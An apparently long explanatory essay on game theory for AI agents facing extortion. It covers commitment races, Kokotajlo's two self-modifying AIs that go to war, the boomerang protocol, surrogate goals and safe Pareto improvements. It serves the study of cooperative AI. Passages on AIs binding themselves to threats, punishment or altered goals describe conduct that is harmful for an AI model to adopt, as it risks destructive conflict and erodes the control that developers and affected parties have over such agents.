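In the second version, Bob is vulnerable only because he can't resist €3. If Carol could verify that his agent would play Bottom regardless, she would stay with Right, he would keep his 10, and Alice would neither collect nor pay anything. An updateless agent would adopt that policy. In the first version, the money goes to Carol, so Bob's self-restraint doesn't help him.

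Bob could instead make Carol a counter-offer. With the numbers above, an extra €1.01 for playing Right is enough to keep her from switching. That leaves Bob with €8.99, which is more than he would have after paying Alice. But if Alice had promised Carol €5 instead of €3, a sufficient counter-offer would cost Bob just over €3, and he would do better to pay Alice's fee.

*Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) works through a counter-offer in a different game. An outsider demands €3 from a player and, if he refuses, gives him €2 for choosing Top. The player refuses, takes the €2 and passes it on to his co-player for choosing Right. He ends up with 9 instead of the 7 he would have had after paying, and the outsider loses €2. A second outsider can also extort the first by threatening to pay the co-player in the same way unless the first gives her €2 of his profit.

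They also simulated learners that shift towards whatever has earned more. Without a counter-offer, these learners declined the demand and took the bonus, because that earned more on average across the co-player's possible actions. The extortioner lost €2 and the target got 6 instead of 7. So a learner that follows its own score, without understanding what is happening, complies with Press and Dyson's extortioner but refuses here.

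Once an agent recognises the scheme, it can apply the calculated-probability rule. Alice gains 2 if Bob pays and loses 3 if he declines, so she loses on average if he pays less than 60% of the time.

Ramírez and colleagues estimate that 56.25% of all two-player, two-action games are open to the first version, and about 16.7% to the second. These percentages count possible orderings of the payoffs, so they don't measure how many real dealings are vulnerable. The analysis also assumes a single stable outcome both before and after the offer, binding promises, and selfish players who all know the game and know that the others are rational. Ramírez and colleagues leave refused payments and counter-offers to later work, and real targets will often have more ways out than Bob does. The finding most likely to apply outside the model is that the best targets are people whose dealings already go well,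 because they have the most to lose from a change.

### Telling the scheme from an ordinary bonus

To notice Alice's scheme, Bob's agent has to track her promises to both Bob and Carol and predict how Carol will respond, which requires a good estimate of Carol's payoffs. An agent that only checks messages for explicit threats will miss the scheme, because Alice's messages contain none.

An agent that refused all conditional payments would miss out on useful deals. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) describes ordinary uses in the market for advice, where an adviser compensates a customer if things turn out badly, or a customer pays extra if they turn out well. Warranties and success fees work this way. Governments also use the exact form of the scheme. In an example from *Game Manipulators*, a government tells car makers to pay a tax or else receive a subsidy for making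 electric cars instead of petrol ones. The car makers may end up worse off, but the public gets cleaner air.

A more selective agent would look for a fee whose only purpose is to stop a payment to somebody else. As with the noisy neighbour, it would have to find out whether that payment would be made even if there were no prospect of a fee. Alice gains nothing when Carol plays Left, so she would pay Carol only to collect a fee from Bob. A manufacturer who sells parts for Left would pay Carol anyway. If he offers to stop for €2, Bob should accept, since Carol's switch to Left would cost Bob €4.

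Conditional payments can also cause harm when nobody intends extortion. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* finds that when an adviser and a customer commit to payments at the same time, they can settle on an outcome worse than any equilibrium of the game without payments.

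## When both sides commit first

A policy of refusing threats protects the Countess only if the Baron learns of it before he commits himself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a committed threatener meeting a committed refuser. Two people share a desert island, and each can tell what the other is disposed to do. One owns a bomb that will destroy the island unless he regularly dials a secret number. He has made himself into someone who carries out every threat, so he can force the other man to work for him. The worker then makes himself into someone who ignores all threats, and his slavery ends, because threatening him no longer gains anything. But one day the owner briefly forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The worker ignores him, and both die.

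Bad timing alone can cause this between strangers, without any lapse of memory. Suppose the Baron is about to bind himself to reveal the affair unless the Countess pays 10, and she is about to bind herself never to pay. If he hears of her vow in time, he drops his plan and she saves 10. If each commits before hearing of the other's vow, she loses 100, which is 90 more than paying would have cost. So the vow is worth making if she thinks it is more than nine times as likely to reach him in time as to reach him too late. He needs odds of more than ten to one, since he gains 10 if he commits first and loses 100 if they both commit. If each is 95% sure of being first, both will commit and lose 100.

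### Why each side hurries

Kokotajlo described the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone created their options out of malice, are bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. They are also cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do. Each agent gains by committing early, even though all of them would do better if they learned more first.

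"First" here refers to who adapts to whom, rather than who acts earlier. An agent that works out what another has committed to and adapts to it has in effect moved second, even if it has only predicted the commitment. Thinking about an opponent is therefore risky, and an agent has a reason to commit while it still knows very little. Kokotajlo has a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks the reader to imagine how badly that would have gone if she could have bound herself to do it.

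Commitments made to resist bullying can also conflict. In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

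The two standards can differ a lot. Suppose the AIs have 100 units of computing power to divide and get nothing if they disagree. The first can use all 100 units, but the second can use only 50. Nash's solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of the most it could use, which is about 67 units for the first and 33 for the second. If the first AI asks for 67 and the second asks for 50, each is asking only for what it considers fair but sees the other's demand as bullying.

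One objection is that an AI clever enough to modify itself would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early begins before the AI is that clever. Another objection is that costly fights are rare among humans. He answers that an AI may be able to bind itself just by altering its code, which would also make its threats easier to believe. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than people and less concerned about their reputations. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but argues that the stakes justify much more work on them.

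### Sixty percent each

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes a simpler case. Two AIs are contesting a resource. Each can lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of it, but the other AI can verify this only after a delay. If both lock in their demands before either can verify the other's, they discover too late that the demands add up to 120%.

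The natural solution seems to be an escape clause that lets each AI demand 60% but settle for 40% if the other has already locked in its demand. The table shows the percentages that A and B receive, in that order, assuming that a conflict destroys the whole resource and that two AIs with escape clauses split it equally.

| | B has no escape clause | B has an escape clause |
|---|---|---|
| A has no escape clause | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
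| A has an escape clause | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is a game of Chicken again, with the AIs now racing over who can leave out the escape clause. If B has a clause, A gets 60 by leaving its own out and 50 by including it. If B has none, A gets 0 without a clause and 40 with one. So A does better without a clause if it is more than 80% sure that B has one. As the Center on Long-Term Risk points out, an AI may fear that others will exploit its willingness to back down, and so stick to an unconditional demand.

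Two AIs that each demand 50% avoid this problem only if they measure the resource in the same way. "Half" of the computing power could mean half of the units or an equal fraction of what each AI can use.

### Can an updateless agent stay out of the race?

A threatener gains by committing first only if the target treats the commitment as fixed and chooses its best response to it. Yudkowsky argued, in reply to Kokotajlo, that races to commit first occur only between agents foolish enough to respond this way. He would accept a demand for 60% with a probability chosen so that the demander gets slightly less on average than an even split would give, however early the demander committed.

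An updateless agent also seems to have no need to hurry, because however long it thinks, it can still act as though it had committed in time. One defender of this view conceded that other parties may find it harder to predict what such an agent will do.

But a threatener could turn himself into something like Samin's stone, a rock with a fixed ultimatum, and refusing a rock seems pointless. Probably the best answer comes from a commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025. The commenter argued that refusal is meant to deter the earlier decision to become a rock, since whoever made that decision could still respond to incentives. If many rocks turn out to be extortionists who made themselves this way, targets will start refusing all rocks, and the tactic will stop working.

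This argument assumes that a threatener has some idea of how targets will respond before he binds himself to carrying out a threat. If he has not thought about targets at all, or wrongly expects them to give in, the prospect of refusal will not deter him. A target who refuses then suffers serious harm without having prevented the threat.

Critics of the updateless solution focus on that gap. An updateless agent's policy is only as good as its prior, the beliefs it started with. In the 60% case, an AI whose prior gives a 90% chance that the other side has an escape clause will leave out its own, because it expects to get 54% without a clause and 49% with one. If the other AI has the same prior, it does the same, and both get nothing. An updateless agent sticks to its policy, but whether two such policies are compatible depends on each agent's prior.

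Yudkowsky argued that updateless agents don't have to avoid learning things. They can learn anything safely, in his view, because they respond to news in the way their earlier selves would have wanted. The critics agree, but point out that the earlier self must still decide which news the agent's actions will depend on. If the agent's demand depends on what the other side does, the other side can manipulate it, and if it doesn't, the agent can't avoid a collision. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't solve this, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned. The critics doubt that any rule solves the problem for every possible prior.

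Critics also argue that the other party can use Yudkowsky's probability rule in reverse, by adopting a policy one level up that penalises agents according to how far their idea of fairness is from its own. Each side is then trying to shape the other's incentives, and each has the same argument for holding firm. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents won't play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level gets $9 out of $10, and will refuse anyone who tries. A critic replied that an agent that refuses also loses the dollar it could have had, and asked why most AIs should share Yudkowsky's intuition about when to accept that loss.

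More intelligence may not help. As a Go program improves, it beats humans more easily, but it doesn't get any better at beating a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing against the copy, because smarter agents are better both at coordinating and at getting a larger share. Which of these abilities improves faster is an open question.

The critics' case assumes that agents make drastic commitments very early, can't undo them, and start with sufficiently different or overconfident beliefs. Commitments to mutual destruction may be rare. One critic granted that an agent would need rather extreme values, with little to lose, to bind itself this way for the sake of a better bargain.

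The two sides disagree less than they seem to in the exchange. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, said he had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic problem he can't solve, and said he had only described what a solution would have to look like. Kokotajlo expects AIs to handle these races better than humans do, but he isn't sure enough to stop working on the problem. The evidence so far consists of thought experiments, which can show that updateless agents might come into conflict but not how often they would.

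### Agreeing not to look, and limiting the damage

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed a simpler defence, in which an agent makes its own commitments before examining the other side's. It then has no reason to rush, since an ultimatum it hasn't seen can't influence it. Two agents that do this may still make overlapping claims, so the post adds a limited punishment. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond the share left for it, plus half a percentage point for each point by which its own share falls short of its claim.

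If both sides claim 51%, each ends up with 47%. The total loss is three times the overlap, the amount by which the claims exceed 100%. If both claim 60%, each ends up with 20%, which is still better than nothing. The penalty is this large so that a side loses by overclaiming. If one side claims 60% and the other 50%, the first ends up with 40% and the second with 30%, so the first would have done better to claim half.

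The post's author soon had doubts. An agent might reasonably make an exception for rocks that became rocks before they could have known about it, and give in to them. If many agents do this, becoming a rock in ignorance becomes advantageous again and the race returns, even though the exception seems harmless because it rewards nobody for responding to it. The author now claims only that limited punishment might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

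Another weakness of refusing to look is that both sides may do it. In Center on Long-Term Risk's model of AI bargaining, an agent that can't yet make the commitment it wants may block itself from learning what the other side has committed to. This shows the other side that an early demand won't influence the agent. If both sides do this, each can commit to a demand that the other hasn't seen.

### The boomerang protocol

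Another remedy is to give agents time to discover a collision before their commitments bind them. *Boomerang* describes a protocol for doing this. It requires a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, that records every commitment and the time when someone made it. The basic rules are:

1. Every commitment is tentative for a fixed period, which nobody can shorten.
2. Before the period ends, the agent submits its final decision to keep or revoke the commitment. It submits this as a hash and reveals the decision once the period is over.
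3. The decision may depend on what happens to another commitment, but only if that other commitment becomes binding first.

The protocol's author illustrates them with a game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, and the one who swerves loses 20. The tentative period is one minute. One second into the game, Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window. A second later Bob, who hasn't noticed, throws out his. Normally they would now crash, but here each wheel will fly back a minute after it was thrown, and its driver can catch it or let it go.

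By then Bob knows that Alice was first. At 0:53 he submits a hidden decision to take back his commitment if she keeps hers, and at 0:55 she submits a hidden decision to keep hers. They reveal these decisions just after the minute is up. Alice's commitment becomes binding, Bob's lapses, and he swerves. He could still have chosen to go straight whatever she did, hoping to frighten her. The author thinks this is much less likely than in ordinary Chicken, because both drivers know who was first and only the second can safely make his decision depend on the other's.

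A fourth rule lets them do better. An agent may let another agent's earlier commitment depend on its own later one, though the other agent may decline. At 0:37, Bob offers to stop, declare publicly that Alice is the braver driver and pay her 1, provided she stops too. Alice agrees to stop if he keeps that promise. She ends up with 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20.

The delay could easily start new races. If agents could end the tentative period early, they would compete to do so. Even with a fixed period, an agent that submits its hidden decision at once suggests that it doesn't intend to back down, so agents would rush to submit. To prevent this, the protocol accepts no final decisions until some time after the commitment. An agent might also tell its opponent what it has decided, which would make the commitment credible too soon. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns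 a decision before the period ends, including the opponent, cancel the commitment.

The fourth rule causes another race because Alice can keep rejecting Bob's offers in the hope of a better one until time runs out. The author would set a deadline for new offers and require a short wait before each rejection, so that both sides know which offer is the last. The aim is to leave only one race, at the very beginning, after which speed no longer matters.

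One reader objected that a revocable commitment is only a statement of intent, and that Alice would prefer an irrevocable one. Another replied that Alice loses nothing under the protocol, because her commitment becomes binding while Bob can still back down. The delay only helps Bob undo a commitment he made because the news of hers was late. This reply is convincing as long as both drivers use the system. The author admits that the hardest part is keeping everyone in the system by making outside commitments more expensive or less credible. Agents could also cheat by announcing a decision publicly and paying a reliable intermediary to submit it for them.

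A more basic drawback for an agent facing extortion is that the protocol rewards whoever commits first, whatever the commitment is. If Alice registers her threat to press the button and Bob's agent registers its refusal a second later, the rules push the agent to withdraw its refusal and pay. The protocol prevents the worst outcome, in which Bob loses $10,000, but it doesn't prevent the extortion.

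### When to commit, and to what

Two agents committed only to refusing extortion can meet without harm, because neither is demanding anything, but two agents that each insist on 60% of the gains will clash. So a designer can commit an agent early to refusing threats, but should be slower to commit it to a share of the gains. The best time to commit it to refusing threats is before it enters service, when nobody has yet threatened it. The designer should also publish that commitment.

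Committing to refuse extortion works only if the commitment is narrow. If an agent counts every offer below its fair share as extortion, its refusal becomes a demand for that share, which can bring it into conflict with an agent that calculates fairness differently. The commitment should therefore cover clear cases such as Alice's button, which is extortion under any plausible default. In hard bargains, the agent should instead follow the rule of giving in with a calculated probability. The commitment also should not include a promise to punish. Kokotajlo's two AIs go to war because they have committed to punishing bullies; if they had merely refused each other's terms, they would have lost only a deal.

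Making an agent updateless is a much broader commitment. Kokotajlo compares it to making many commitments at once, and the Center on Long-Term Risk counts even a resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad he couldn't bind himself to it. A designer who isn't sure about an agent's starting beliefs has the same reason for caution. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's bargaining model, an agent can make partial commitments early and settle on a complete bargaining policy only after it has learned more. For example, a developer could publish a norm that the agent bargains impartially, without yet fixing what share it will accept.

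The agent should be able to revise its idea of a fair split, its estimate of what a threat would cost, and its list of what counts as extortion, but it is hard to allow this without rewarding pressure. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post suggested that an agent follow its usual bargaining procedure unless the other party gives reasons that convince a separate part of the agent that only examines arguments. Kokotajlo liked the idea, as long as this part reasons about principles and not about how to get the best result against a particular opponent. Carol could then change the agent's mind by showing that her machine is worth more than the agent thought, but not by showing that she has committed to scrapping it.

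Kokotajlo warns that an agent working out exceptions to its policy may realise that a certain kind of threatener will threaten it whatever it does, and add an exception for that kind. Others then have a reason to become that kind of threatener. A designer could reduce this risk by applying revisions only to demands that arrive after the change, so that nobody can profit from the current threat by forcing a revision. But an agent that had made an honest mistake would then have to turn down one good deal before it could accept the next.

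An early commitment can also rule out better arrangements that nobody has thought of yet. The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that AIs or their developers will lock out safe Pareto improvements in this way, which would leave every party at least as well off. The designer can commit the agent to refusing Alice's $1,000 demand and leave open what happens after the refusal.

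## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

An agent that refuses threats will sometimes see one carried out, because the threatener misjudged the agent or had already committed to following through. A surrogate goal makes this less harmful. It is an extra goal that the principal does not care about but the agent defends as seriously as the things the principal values. If threateners target the surrogate goal, carrying out a threat destroys nothing the principal wants.

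According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the center in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it and was the first to publish it, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea in an article on keeping AI designs away from the very worst outcomes.

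### Burning $100

Suppose Bob owns a shop. Alice demands $60 from his agent and says that otherwise she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the shop, which would cost Bob $1,000 in sales. A surrogate goal would work like this:

1. Before Alice makes any threat, Bob's agent comes to mind her burning $100 as much as her spending $100 on hostile advertisements, and lets her know.
2. Alice can now threaten to do either. Each would cost her $100 if the agent refused, and the agent is equally likely to pay in both cases.
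3. To give her a reason to switch, the agent treats a threat to burn $95 as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. Burning is now slightly cheaper for Alice, so she threatens that.
4. If the agent pays, Bob loses $60, as he would have before. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she is $95 poorer and Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the agent pays 60% of the time, which is low enough that Alice loses on average with either threat. If she makes one anyway, Bob loses an average of $436 if she threatens to advertise and $36 if she threatens to burn money.

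The surrogate goal doesn't make the agent harder to extort. The agent still pays in six cases out of ten, and Alice has slightly more reason to try because a refusal costs her $5 less. Baumann says the trick addresses only the harm from carrying out threats, and that losing resources to extortionists needs a separate solution. An agent can combine a surrogate goal with other defences.

The target doesn't have to care about burning money. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a bargaining policy "concession-equivalent" if the target is as likely to give in to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible threat against its original goal. The policy can include a discount, like Alice's $5, to compensate the threatener for the risk that the target won't respond as promised. Developers could try to train a language model to respond this way without changing its goals.

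### What a workable surrogate needs

Baumann's example is an agent that wants money but cares even more about staying alive. It adds the goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, so that extortionists will threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill the agent.

The sphere is so specific because a surrogate goal should not interfere with the agent's ordinary business. Almost nobody makes such spheres, so the agent rarely has to act on the goal unless somebody threatens it. Baumann also suggests a dormant goal, which the agent has only when somebody makes a threat. The agent would then not object if Alice burned money for fun. But it would need to recognise threats, which brings back the problem of telling extortion from trade.

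The surrogate must also be separate from the original goal. If the agent's surrogate were preventing murder, a death threat would target both goals. Even with a separate surrogate, a threatener who wants to frighten the agent as much as possible may threaten both. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate with no limit on how bad an outcome can be, such as one where bigger spheres are worse. The threatener can then raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger sphere, without threatening the original goal.

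Baumann's most demanding requirement is "threatener-neutrality", which means the surrogate should make threats neither more nor less attractive to threateners. An agent whose surrogate makes threats more attractive will receive more of them. If the surrogate makes threats less attractive, threateners may punish agents for adopting surrogates, and they would aim the punishment at the original goal, because that is what an agent cares about when deciding whether to adopt a surrogate.

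Getting this balance right requires knowing the threatener's costs. Suppose Alice owns a competing shop, so her advertisements would also bring her $30 in profit. Their net cost to her would then be only $70, and she would rather advertise than burn $95. The agent would have to treat her burning slightly less than $70 as equivalent to the advertisements. But that would make threats cheaper for a threatener who gains nothing from the advertisements. Costs also change over time, as the price of platinum does. Baumann suggests a rule that picks a surrogate to suit the circumstances, but considers this a difficult problem.

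Alice must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. An agent that only pretends to have it could ignore threats against that goal, but if Alice sees through the pretence, she will threaten the original goal. An agent that really minds Alice burning money would rather she didn't know, so Baumann recommends announcing the surrogate goal before adopting it. This may be less of a problem with AI systems, because developers can include the surrogate goal from the start and a threatener may be able to check for it by running a simulation.

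Having several targets adds another difficulty. If Alice's advertisements would hurt every shop in the street and each shop's agent has a different surrogate, one advertising campaign still threatens them all, but burning money threatens only Bob's agent. If they all share one surrogate, a threat meant for one shop can cost the others money too. Baumann would like surrogates to overlap to the same degree as the original goals. He doesn't know how separate agents would agree on such a scheme, or whether each would stick to it when a rarer surrogate might attract fewer threats.

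Yudkowsky thought the idea failed because the modified agent wouldn't want to stay as it was. An agent that minds platinum spheres has a reason to protect itself with a second surrogate, or to delete the first. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its goals as they are, though he isn't sure how to build this in. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals. It would respond to threats as if it minded the spheres, because that policy looked best at the start.

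Baumann also considers a surrogate goal whose violation would do good. Bob's agent could treat a $100 gift to his favourite charity as a disaster, so that carrying out a threat would help the charity. Baumann calls this version particularly brittle, and unless the goal were dormant, the agent would also discourage donations when no one was threatening it.

### A war without armies

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change that leaves every party at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the general idea with an example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them.

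Each country can use its army to invade the desert, or give up the desert and defend its existing territory. It can also go without an army and either send only its leader to claim the desert or stay at home. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

| | Bobbesia invades | Defends | Claims unarmed | Stays home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland invades | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Defends | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
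| Claims unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Stays home | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so only the four outcomes in the top left corner are realistic. Each parliament leaves the choice to a commission it trusts to bargain well. But even brilliant commissions may both decide to invade, and the parliaments don't know how likely that is.

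They can still improve matters by giving both commissions new instructions. Neither may raise an army, and each must treat two unarmed claims as if they were as bad as a war, perhaps because its pay depends on it. The commissions then face this game:

| | Bobbesia claims unarmed | Stays home |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland claims unarmed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Stays home | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the top left corner of the first table, so the commissions should bargain as they would have with armies. If both would have invaded, both now send their leaders. The commissions regard this as a disaster, but each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. In the other three cases, the countries get what they would have got anyway.

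The general definition compares an original game *G* with a replacement game *G′*. In *G′*, the representatives choose from some or all of their original actions, and the principals can tell them to value the outcomes differently. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome the representatives reach in *G*, and let *u* be the principals' true payoffs. Then *G′* is an SPI on *G* if

*u*(Π(*G′*)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) for every principal, with certainty.

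An SPI is strict if at least one principal also has some chance of doing better. Oesterheld and Conitzer want a guarantee that holds even when the principals have no estimate of how often their representatives would have gone to war. In this game, one could estimate that from a symmetric equilibrium in which each side invades a quarter of the time. Each country then averages 0.75 by default and 1 with the new instructions.

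The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an action that is worse than some other action no matter what the opponent does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale on which each side measures its payoffs.

Each country must make its instructions depend on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could invade and get 5 while Aliceland got −5. Aliceland could instead give its representative a program that plays the replacement game if Bobbesia's program contains the same instruction, and invades otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that neither side gains by deviating from such a pair of programs if the default gives each side at least what it could secure alone.

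Sometimes one side can make the improvement by itself. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource, and the second wastes effort guarding it because the first is tempted to steal it. The first robot's owner commits it not to steal, but has it choose between projects as if it were still stealing from a guarded supply. The second robot can then stop guarding, and both owners gain. A designer who adds a surrogate goal is attempting a similar one-sided improvement, since threateners don't have to agree to it.

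### Paying with real money

The commissions in the desert example require the representatives to dread a harmless outcome. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies an alternative that uses true payoffs. The players first commit to how they will act for each combination of symbolic choices, then make those choices, for example by writing them on slips of paper.

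One example is a version of Chicken in which the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver a payoff of 8 and the second a payoff of 0. The second driver would never concede by default, because swerving is always better for him, but the first driver can pay him to.

| What the slips say | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
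| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays him 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays him 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays him 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the two games have the same structure, and no outcome is worse for either driver. The drivers still crash in five out of twelve cases when both slips say "dare". If they agreed never to crash, daring would be less risky, so both would probably dare more often, and the improvement would no longer be safe.

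Sauerberg and Oesterheld also find that committing to destroy some of one's own payoff can make an SPI possible where none existed, because it keeps an outcome from becoming too attractive. In randomly generated games, payments between the players made SPIs substantially more common and more valuable. These arrangements depend on the players keeping their promises. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions.

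### When conflict is cheap, why give in?

Once Bob's agent has a surrogate goal, Bob has little reason to want the agent to pay. If it refuses every threat to burn money, his average loss falls from $36 to zero. But if Alice expects this, she will go back to threatening him with advertisements. The improvement is safe only if the agent gives in as often as it would have without the surrogate goal.

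Critics illustrate this with a caravan and some bandits. By default, the bandits threaten the caravan with real weapons, and the caravan gives in. Both sides could instead agree to use harmless weapons and treat them as real. The caravan's payoff is listed first.

| | Real weapons | Harmless weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Caravan gives in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Caravan resists | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Harmless weapons are better for the bandits whatever the caravan does. But once the bandits use them, the merchant who owns the caravan does better by ordering it to resist. He then gets 9, and the bandits' payoff falls from 3 to -1. If the bandits can foresee this and commit first, they will keep their real weapons.

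What happens to the bandits can also happen to someone useful. Suppose rangers keep the road free of monsters and collect a toll. If the merchants stop paying because refusing no longer harms them, the rangers will leave for other work, and the merchants will no longer have a safe road.

Defenders agree that the merchant must commit both to treating harmless weapons as real and to giving in as often as he would if harmless weapons didn't exist. One way to do this is to hire a negotiator and base his pay on what each outcome would have been worth if the weapons were real. The negotiator then has no reason to listen if the merchant begs him to hold out. But the merchant could still hire a tougher negotiator, and it would be hard to prove that he had done so because of the harmless weapons.

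This can happen without anyone intending it. If a company tries several agents and keeps those that earn the most, it will end up with agents that refuse more often, because refusing now has milder consequences. Reputation might counteract this. If bandits can tell which merchants keep their promises, they can use harmless weapons against those merchants and real ones against the rest, which gives merchants a reason to keep the promise. Otherwise, the merchants who resist do best. Surrogate goals therefore look more promising for an agent that makes all its own decisions after adopting one than for a company that keeps replacing its agents.

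Some threateners will ignore the surrogate. They may not believe in it, or they may want the harm itself, like a kidnapper who wants publicity. The Baron who exposes one countess to frighten nineteen others gains nothing by burning money instead, unless the other nineteen mind that too. Baumann points out that the agent still has its original goal and will respond to such threats as before, so the surrogate hasn't made things worse. That is true only if the surrogate hasn't led the agent to bargain harder in the meantime.

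A threatener may also turn the arrangement down to look tough, hoping for a better offer next time. This is hard to prevent when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and don't know each other's payoffs. If SPIs work, people may already be using them, as when two people settle a quarrel by shouting and never come to blows. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as an imperfect historical precedent. Companies have a further reason to hold back, since competition law limits their freedom to spare each other a costly price war. An SPI protects only the parties to it, so one that prevented a price war would deprive customers of the lower prices.

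According to the center, Oesterheld himself has identified a gap in the argument for SPIs. One can show that an SPI beats the default without comparing it with every other strategy the parties could have used. Bob's agent does better with a surrogate goal than without one, but this alone doesn't explain why it should prefer the surrogate to, say, a well-publicised policy of refusal.

### Programs that renegotiate

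The parties can also disagree about which SPI to use. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines this problem and when each party would want to take part. In its model, the principals simultaneously submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Unlike Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments, the principals have beliefs about what the others will submit, and each chooses the program that looks best given those beliefs.

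In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. They must both name the same slot, or no meeting takes place.

| What the assistants name | First principal's payoff | Second principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both name slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both name slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both name slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They name different slots | 0 | 0 |

If each principal is confident that the other will yield, the first assistant insists on slot 1 and the second on slot 2, and both get nothing. A renegotiation program can rescue them:

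1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default instructions.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, each program names an outcome that is at least as good for both.
4. If they name the same one, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

A principal seems to lose nothing by adding this procedure. If the other side doesn't renegotiate or wants a different improvement, the default applies. If everyone agrees on an improvement, nobody is worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each principal is willing to use such a program, whatever its default, as long as the principal is certain that the others won't punish it for doing so. They assume that a principal renegotiates when renegotiating and not renegotiating look equally good to it.

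But the assistants could collide again in step 3 if one proposes slot 1 and the other slot 2. To avoid this, each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on how the other program chooses its set. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the shared outcomes, chosen so that no other shared outcome is better for both.

This guarantees each party at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other. In the scheduling game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them, so each party's lowest payoff among them is 1. The first assistant can safely accept slot 3 because the second gets no more from it than from giving in completely, so accepting doesn't reward the second for holding out. The second can reason the same way, so they meet in slot 3 at worst.

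The proof doesn't guarantee the parties more than this minimum. A lottery between slots 1 and 2 would give each party 2 on average, but each may expect the other to give way almost completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the parties can then end up barely above the guaranteed minimum, even after many rounds of renegotiation.

In the case of Alice's button, the guarantee limits Bob's losses but could also encourage Alice to threaten him. Suppose Bob can pay Alice up to $1,000 or burn the same amount. Alice's program makes a threat and Bob's refuses, so by default Alice would lose $500 and Bob $10,000. In the efficient outcomes, Alice leaves the button alone and Bob pays her between $0 and $1,000, so her lowest payoff is $0 and his is −$1,000. They could both get these lowest payoffs if Bob burned $1,000 and Alice left the button alone. This would save Bob $9,000, but it would also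 save Alice the $500 that a refusal would otherwise cost her. If she threatens Bob only because a refusal no longer costs her anything, he would have been better off without the procedure.

The proof rules this out by assuming that each principal is certain of two things. The first is that, unless the programs actually renegotiate, the others treat a program that can renegotiate just as they would treat its default. The second is that, if the principal accepts additional outcomes that give the others nothing extra, they won't respond by withdrawing outcomes they would otherwise have accepted. In Alice's case, Bob has to believe that his program's ability to renegotiate won't make her more likely to threaten him.

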